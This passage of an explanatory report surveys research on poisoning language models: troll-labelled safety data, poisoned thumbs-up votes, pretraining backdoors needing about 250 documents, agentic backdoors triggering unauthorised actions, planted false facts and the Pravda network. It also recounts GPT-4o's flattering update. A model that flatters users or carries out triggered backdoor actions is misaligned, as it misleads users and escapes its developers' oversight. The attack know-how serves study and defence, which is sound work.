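Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label for message $x$, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. The method deletes messages with low scores, so it is more likely to keep a message with a doubtful label if the user's other labels look right.

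The table gives the final error rates. "Gaslight" trolls send only disguised abuse and label all of it safe. The last row shows the error rates the classifier could achieve if the developer knew exactly which examples to remove.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who flip most labels | Trolls who label everything safe | Users who often label at random | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
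| Delete suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Deleting both suspicious users and suspicious messages worked best against most trolls. Trolls tend to offend repeatedly, so their other messages help expose them. Deleting only users threw out too many correct labels, because even a troll who flips 80% of labels gets some right. When there were no trolls, most of the methods did slight harm by discarding honest labels.

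All the methods in the table made results worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training set held no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. Without them, the classifier that looks for suspicious labels cannot learn that such messages are unsafe, and it tends to accept the trolls' labels.

### What BlenderBot 3's users wrote

The half-and-half mix was an assumption, but the researchers also studied real data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. The other poor messages included off-topic and nonsensical ones. These figures are shares of messages, not users, and someone who sends a nonsensical message may be bored or testing the chatbot. Still, they suggest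 that a developer who trains on everything users type will collect a lot of bad text even without an organised campaign.

The researchers then tested the combined score on 527 messages from 81 conversations. It identified the bad messages more accurately than a method that judged each message separately. The researchers didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, so the effect of filtering on the chatbot's replies is unknown.

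### Votes as training examples

Many chatbots let users give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This vote gives the user less control than a typed message, because the model writes the answer and the user only approves or rejects it. Developers have widely regarded votes as low-risk training data for this reason, and because the votes of many users should dilute those of a few.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could nevertheless teach a model false facts. They mostly used a training method called KTO, whose loss is

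$$L = \text{average of}\;\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}$$

The average covers all the rated answers. $f$ is 1 if the user voted the answer up and −1 if they voted it down. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the model's probability of giving the answer now, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is its probability before this training, so $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have moved overall, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

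If $\beta$ is 1 and $z_0$ is 0, the loss for an upvoted answer starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 when the answer becomes twice as likely. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely, whether or not they are true.

An attacker must first get the model to write the false statement, because no one can vote for it until then. The researchers told the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approved the false one whenever it appeared. They used GPT-5 only to check this step, and it produced the false statement in 43% of tries.

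### False facts from one user's votes

The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. One set of poisoned ratings favoured the claim that a "wag" is an African animal, although no such animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards. For false stock-market news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

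The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it does with real users. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to its original answer. It did the same with the stock-market news, even when up to 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. Poisoned ratings were more effective at promoting something the model could already write. After 200 poisoned ratings in favour of an insecure way of connecting to a website, 60% of the model's programs contained the flaw.

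When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training data, 93% of the model's free-form answers contained the false claim. Training on ratings can therefore teach facts, and ordinary users were limited because they could influence the data only indirectly, through prompts and votes.

Adding honest ratings did little to protect the model. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, it still chose the false stock-market news in 73% of multiple-choice tests. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as it did in the experiments with planted web documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings had little effect because they changed the model in unrelated ways, much like the reviews of other products in the earlier counting example. Ratings from honest users who asked about the stock market and rejected the false news might have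 protected the model better.

The researchers also tried DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They describe its results as comparable, but the false claim appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers. A large company's training may differ from the experiment by collecting far more than 10,000 ratings, combining them with other signals and screening out suspicious accounts.

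### Flattery without an attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one likely cause of the flattery. The update had added these votes as a further reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company also mentioned changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and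 to how recent its data was, and called its assessment early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The votes for flattery came from many people and concerned many subjects, and nobody was attacking the model. In the "wag" experiment, one user cast all the poisoned votes, and they all concerned one subject. Meta's methods for finding trolls would not have helped with flattery, because they pick out users who disagree with the rest, and if most people upvote flattery, those are the users who downvote it.

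Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the results of the standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company measured such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal it had added to the training, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning users' approval.

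### How long a vote takes to reach the model

In 2023, Weeks and colleagues named ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika as services that train on users' conversations. OpenAI's process is much slower than the one Microsoft planned for Tay. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each candidate version went through automatic tests, hands-on checks by staff, safety tests and a small trial with users. An attacker would therefore have to wait to learn whether a false vote had any effect, and the company has time to notice a problem.

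OpenAI did not explain how it screens votes, or whether it discounts accounts that vote strangely. After withdrawing the update, it said it would add tests for flattery and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when other results looked good. Those tests could catch another model that flatters everyone, but they would probably miss a false claim about a single subject.

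## How many poisoned documents does a large language model need to see?

Developers train larger language models on more text. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of that text, larger models are harder to poison because the attacker needs more documents. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger model is no harder to poison, and its bigger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them. The 520-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier would need about 11 trillion tokens of training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 11 billion tokens, or millions of web pages, while a fixed number might be a few hundred documents.

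### Poison as a share of the training set

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison a language model's pretraining and check whether the effect lasted through post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers.

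They tried to plant four kinds of behaviour, each in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
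| Favouring one product, or making a false comparison | No | Models favoured the planted answer more often |

The last behaviour affects anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as the sizes of Texas and California. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer. They tested the models on questions that were not in the training set.

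That behaviour did not survive, perhaps because safety training directly counteracts compliance with harmful requests. The trigger still often made those models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish output, the easiest behaviour to plant. The behaviour survived post-training when 0.001% of training tokens were poisoned, or one in 100,000, but did not clearly survive at 0.0001%.

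The researchers considered 0.1% realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source collection and, by the estimate described earlier, an attacker could falsify 6.5% of Wikipedia, or nearly 0.3% of the collection. The same calculation for *Olmo 3*, which uses far less of Wikipedia, gives about 0.003%.

This experiment could not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. A poisoned share of 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens.

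### How to measure gibberish

Researchers measure gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

The part in brackets is the average loss per token, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to score the answers and counted any with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish.

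A later team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an average rise of more than 50 as a success. Ordinary output from their models had a perplexity of roughly 10 to 50, so a rise of 50 at least doubled it. They chose this threshold by looking at the text, which was noticeably degraded above it. The exact threshold matters little, because the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

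### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is by Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. Larger models were therefore trained on more clean text, as they would be in practice.

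Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger and hundreds of random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, which produced 72 models in all.

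The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The last column of the table, taken from charts that Anthropic published with the study, shows roughly how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on when the trigger began to produce gibberish.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Poisoned documents read before gibberish |
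|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and perhaps slightly fewer. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, raising perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

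Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. The extra runs with the two smaller models help separate these effects because they varied the amount of clean text without changing the model. Quadrupling the clean text, from half the usual amount to double, made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed. Nobody has tested a much wider range at one model size, so dilution could still have some effect that the main result doesn't show.

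### Documents or tokens?

The two studies' results are closer when measured in poisoned tokens than in percentages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gibberish attack started to work reliably between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their threshold was between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens.

The studies' results differ more when the poison is counted in documents. Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents, each with 256 bytes of random text, so a million tokens would have taken thousands of them. Neither study tested the effect of length separately, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold for other lengths. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into a training set could make that page longer.

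The 250 reader comments in the earlier estimate would also contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in this experiment.

### From English to German

Souly and colleagues also planted a less crude behaviour than producing gibberish, one that kept the output meaningful. After a trigger, the model was to continue an English text in German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy that its developers had saved halfway through training, instead of starting from scratch.

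The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. Without the trigger, the model rarely switched to German, even after a similar phrase.

The arrangement of the examples also mattered. A training program reads examples in batches, here of 1,024, and adjusts the model's parameters once after each batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batches, it took more of them to poison the model. They suspect that the model has to be adjusted on poisoned examples a certain number of times, however many of them each batch contains. Planted web pages would normally be scattered across many batches, so if they are right, each page would have more effect.

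In another test, the researchers inserted batches made up entirely of poisoned examples after the model had trained on about a quarter, half or nearly all of its training text. Four such batches were enough to poison the model each time. Earlier training on clean text gave it no noticeable protection.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers used a hundred times as much clean data. The researchers fitted a formula to those results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set's size. They warn that other formulas might fit about as well.

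Several researchers worked on more than one of these studies. *SilentCall*, by a separate team (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), also found in 161 fine-tuning runs that whether the attack works depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the behaviour this team planted needed at least 750.

### How a backdoor wears off

Training on clean text after the poison weakens a backdoor. Once Pythia was switching to German almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained it on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. It fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusions from the differences.

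In one run, each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount of the effect. This would do little to weaken an attack whose documents are spread through the whole training set, since the model would still be trained on some of them near the end.

Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. Fine-tuning Pythia on these brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

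That test favours the defender, because the examples oppose the behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the post-training was unrelated to the gibberish trigger, and the backdoor survived.

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, so their result shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot.

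### Why a fixed number can be enough

The counting model from the start of this report helps to explain the result. Suppose $b$ poisoned documents follow a certain phrase with the attacker's text, and $a$ clean documents follow it with something else. A neural network also needs some evidence before it changes its behaviour, which we can represent by a constant $s$. The chance of the attacker's text after that phrase is then

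$$P = \frac{b}{a + b + s}$$

To raise this chance to one half, the attacker needs $b = a + s$ documents.

A made-up trigger appears in no clean documents, so $a$ is zero and the attacker needs $s$ documents, however large the training set. For an ordinary subject, $a$ grows with the training set. Suppose $s$ is 200 and one document in a million contradicts the attacker's claim:

| Documents in the training set | Needed for a made-up trigger | Needed for the ordinary subject |
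|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 200 | 1,200 |
| 10 billion | 200 | 10,200 |

When the training set is large, an attack on an ordinary subject requires close to a fixed share of poisoned documents. Differences in how much clean text competes with the poison may therefore largely explain the dispute over whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share. In the translation experiments, likewise, an attacker needed more false translations of "immigrants" when the corpus held more correct ones.

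Only text that contradicts the poison counts towards $a$. A well-known company may appear in millions of documents, few of which mention the claim an attacker wants to plant. The figures in the table illustrate the reasoning and do not predict how much poison a real model would need.

### What a trained network adds

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically analysed a classifier small enough to solve exactly. They asked how strong a trigger must be (how far it must move an input from ordinary inputs) when an attacker controls only a small share of the examples.

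The success of a hidden trigger depends on $\pi$, the poisoned share of the training data, and $\alpha$, the strength of the trigger. If a model has fixed features and can only change how much weight it gives each one, success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that can learn new features builds a detector for the trigger itself, and success then depends on $\pi\alpha^4$.

If the attacker's share of the training data falls to a hundredth of what it was, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong to fool a model that doesn't learn features, but only about 3.2 times as strong to fool one that does. In experiments with image classifiers, attackers had the same advantage when the network could learn features. Modern language models also learn features, which may help explain why a small amount of poison can affect them.

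However, this theory does not predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. It requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned share of the training data falls, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in all their models. Their made-up word may have been so unlike ordinary text that it was strong enough even at the smallest share, but Seddik and Seddik do not show this for language models.

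### Damage to ordinary text

Another theory from September 2026 deals with a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, with no trigger involved. In terms of the types of poisoning described earlier, this is indiscriminate damage. They trained pairs of poisoned and clean models and measured

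$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with the model's size and the length of its training.

To explain the formula, the researchers solved a simplified model that learns many separate features, each from its own examples. The exponent $a$ depends on how many clean examples there are for each feature. It also depends on a number $q$ that describes how often extreme examples occur:

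- **Few clean examples per feature:** $a = q/(q+2)$. A single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones for its feature. Most features receive no poison and stay correct.
- **Many clean examples per feature:** $a = 2 - 2/q$. Every feature receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

With $q = 2$, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

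In both formulas, the average damage shrinks as the poisoned share does, so neither implies that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. But an attacker planting a backdoor cares about one feature, not the average. For a single feature, the simplified model can imply either a constant number or a constant share, depending on what the larger training set adds. If it adds new features and leaves the number of clean examples per feature unchanged, a fixed number of poisoned examples does the same harm to its target as before. If it adds clean examples of the same feature, the attacker needs a constant share of poisoned examples.

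That last step goes beyond what Halder and colleagues calculated. They also say that the link between their simplified model and real language models rests on assumptions not yet established. But their reasoning, like the counting model, implies that the amount of competing clean text determines how much the poison matters.

### Lessons harder than gibberish

To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop making sense after a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more demanding backdoor, meant to make a model that operates a computer take a particular unauthorised action when it met a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining text and then put the models through several stages of clean post-training.

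In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the planted action at least once in 32 attempts for 20% of test prompts when 0.1% of its training data was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the figure fell to 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models.

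The comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues tested their models before post-training, and Hu and colleagues tested each of the lower rates only once. But it suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a behaviour is not always 250.

Larger models were easier to poison in this study. With a more effective trigger and 0.1% poison, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences between companies faded more after fine-tuning in larger models. This may be partly because a preference has to compete with ordinary text about both companies, but the two studies also used different post-training.

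False beliefs seem to need more documents than gibberish does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 500 to 40,000 documents that supported a false claim. Models usually began to accept the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. At about 500 tokens per document, that is 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for gibberish. And because this was fine-tuning, the false documents were not diluted by billions of tokens of web text.

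More documents do not always make a model much more likely to believe a false fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from documents about 40 false facts. Its rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500.

False statements can nevertheless displace a fact a model has already learned without outnumbering the true ones. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that repeating false statements during continued pretraining made models switch from right answers to wrong ones, rather than only making them less certain. The simple counting model does not account for recent repetition outweighing older, more plentiful evidence.

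Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons, such as the one about Texas and California, would be the most natural way to test whether planting a false belief in pretraining depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They tried these comparisons only at 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, so their experiment does not show how much less would have worked.

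### Text that is not in the training set

All the experiments described so far used documents that contained the planted behaviour or stated the false claim. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a model a response that appeared nowhere in its training set. They wanted to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and later checks whether a suspect model connects the two.

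The method relies on the way training adjusts parameters. Each example pushes them in a certain direction, called the gradient. The researchers worked out the direction in which the secret pair would push, then searched for other texts that push in nearly the same direction:

$$\max_{x}\;\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{secret}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when training on text $x$ changes the model in the same direction as training on the secret pair, and 0 when the two directions are perpendicular. A model trained on enough texts with a high cosine learns part of the secret even if the pair itself is not in its training data. Wallace and colleagues used a related idea to keep a film's name out of their poisoned reviews.

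Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough for a clear result, and in one test 0.001% was enough. For a model trained on 5 billion tokens, 0.001% is 50,000 tokens.

Their standard of success was low, however. They counted a secret token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely choices, even if the model wouldn't write it. Each token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of meeting this standard by luck, so a few matches are strong evidence that someone used the dataset. But these matches don't show that the method could make a chatbot state a false sentence. Planting the secret directly worked better than planting it indirectly.

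The owner must know the model's design and how it divides text into tokens, and needs a similar trained model to create the texts. The researchers also inserted the texts more than once, so removing duplicates would weaken the effect. Because they did not vary the amount of clean text separately from the amount of poison, their results do not help to determine whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned texts or their share of the training data.

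### Beyond 13 billion parameters

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 250-document test when pretraining a model with more than 13 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, about one training token in 620,000 was poisoned. In a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up one token in 26 million. The trend across the four model sizes suggests that 250 documents could still be enough to cause gibberish, but the trend would have to hold across a further 40-fold increase in training text.

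In its account of the study, Anthropic said it was unclear how far the pattern would continue or whether it would apply to more complex behaviours. A year later, Hu and colleagues expected commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but could not afford the training runs to check.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several rates and test which still work at the end of training. This could show how many poisoned documents a large model needs to see.

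## Can planted text make a chatbot state false facts?

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. Controlled experiments show that training a model on false text can make it state false facts. But nearly all the cases that have made the news seem to have happened through retrieval, including some that reporters attributed to poisoned training data.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating it. Developers need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so the app must have found the page by searching the web.

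### Telling training from retrieval

The simplest way to test where a false answer came from is to switch off the chatbot's search function and ask again in a new conversation. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from a web page. If it stays, the model either learned it in training or made it up. Asking several unrelated models can help tell which, because they seldom invent the same detail. Some products don't let users switch off search, so the most reliable version of the test uses a downloaded model with no internet connection.

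Dates can also help show whether a chatbot learned a story in training. A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in December 2023 cannot have learned a story in training that first appeared in 2025, so it must have got the story from a fetched page or the user's question, or produced it by chance. A story older than the cutoff could have come from training or from one of these other sources.

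Links under an answer show which pages the chatbot fetched, but not whether the answer depends on them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised an article. They give the article's first sentence to a model that has only been through pretraining and check whether it continues the text word for word. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, used this method to look for propaganda. A long exact match is strong evidence that the article was in the training set, but models memorise only some of what they train on, so an article may have been included even if there is no match. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about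 the subject.

### False medical articles in the Pile

The best-known experiment on planting false text in training data is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They worked with copies of the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, which came up in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the text on one field's topics, and trained models on the altered copies.

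Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that clinicians reviewed the models' text for harm without knowing which model had produced it. The poisoned models wrote more harmful text on the topics the researchers had targeted, and on medical topics they had not targeted.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poison. For vaccines, Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate.

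The evidence at this lowest rate is weaker than the headlines suggested. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one in 26 experiments. TechSpot reports that at this rate over 7% of answers contained errors, but the poison accounts for only part of that figure because clean models make medical errors too.

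Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training set. Fewer articles might be enough, as in the 250-document experiments, but those used a made-up trigger, so their result may not apply to an ordinary subject like vaccines.

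On five standard medical tests, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. As with BLEU in translation, little of the test material covers the poisoned topics. Many medical tests are also multiple-choice. In other experiments, Tian and Rizoiu found that some models gave the true answer a higher score than the false one but stated the false one when they had to write a reply, so these models would pass a multiple-choice test.

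Further training on instructions and more careful prompts did not repair the damage, so the researchers built a check on the model's output. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up their relations in the graph and flags statements that the graph does not support. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The figure does not measure how often the check flags correct statements, which could easily happen when a new treatment is missing from the graph. The check's advantage is that it works the same way whether a false statement came from training or from a web page.

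### Which falsehoods take hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested which kinds of falsehood can be trained into a model, a question the medical study did not answer. They tried 24 false facts of four kinds. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treated the fact as true.

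| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold |
| Plausible event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold |
| Technical claim that sounds right | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold |
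| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge |

To challenge the model, the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model usually kept to the claim unless the claim was absurd. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference.

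The false facts also affected tasks that did not mention them. A model trained to state that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong figure when writing software for an oven. The variety of the training documents mattered a lot, and the false facts carried over less well when the documents were rewordings of a single text.

Facts that the researchers put only in the prompt had a much weaker effect. The model used them in its answers but often dropped them when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, even models trained to accept facts from the prompt dropped them when someone argued. Retrieval also adds text to the prompt, so a chatbot that abandons a false claim at the first objection may have got it from a web page. This is weak evidence, because the prompts in these experiments were not search results, and chatbots also abandon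 true claims when users wrongly dispute them.

*Layer of Truth* trained four pretrained models further on only a mix of true and false statements about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The true answer still had an advantage when true and false statements were equally common, presumably because the models had already learned it in pretraining.

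In that study, answers about well-known, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. This seems to contradict the result for gravity, but all the false answers in the study were believable, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. How familiar a fact is and how absurd its replacement sounds may separately affect how easily planted text changes an answer.

### What a model does with a false fact

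Asking a model directly about a false fact can misrepresent the harm done by planting it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each of several countries. When asked to complete sentences about the capital, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question lists four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them. The program picks the city that best fits the answers. For any two cities, four of the seven questions list one but not the other, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result.

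The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, but it also made other mistakes. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A third city may be the best match if some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

Training on the true capitals afterwards did not always repair this. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced true ones, the retrained models again preferred the right capital at least 96.4% of the time, but in the game they were right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Models never trained on false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the researchers had added the false statements alongside true ones, as someone planting web pages would, the models scored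 82.7% after correction. These repair results come from a single small model.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, taken from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences and had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose, but the posts said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

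Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched the model's answers for 183 would miss more than half of the false stories. The researchers varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to find out which had caused the false story. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" produced it in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that mentioned charges instead never produced it, even with the number 183.

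### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to plant false claims in real chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own articles. The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) count 3.6 million articles in 2024 and conclude that the network publishes for machines, not human readers.

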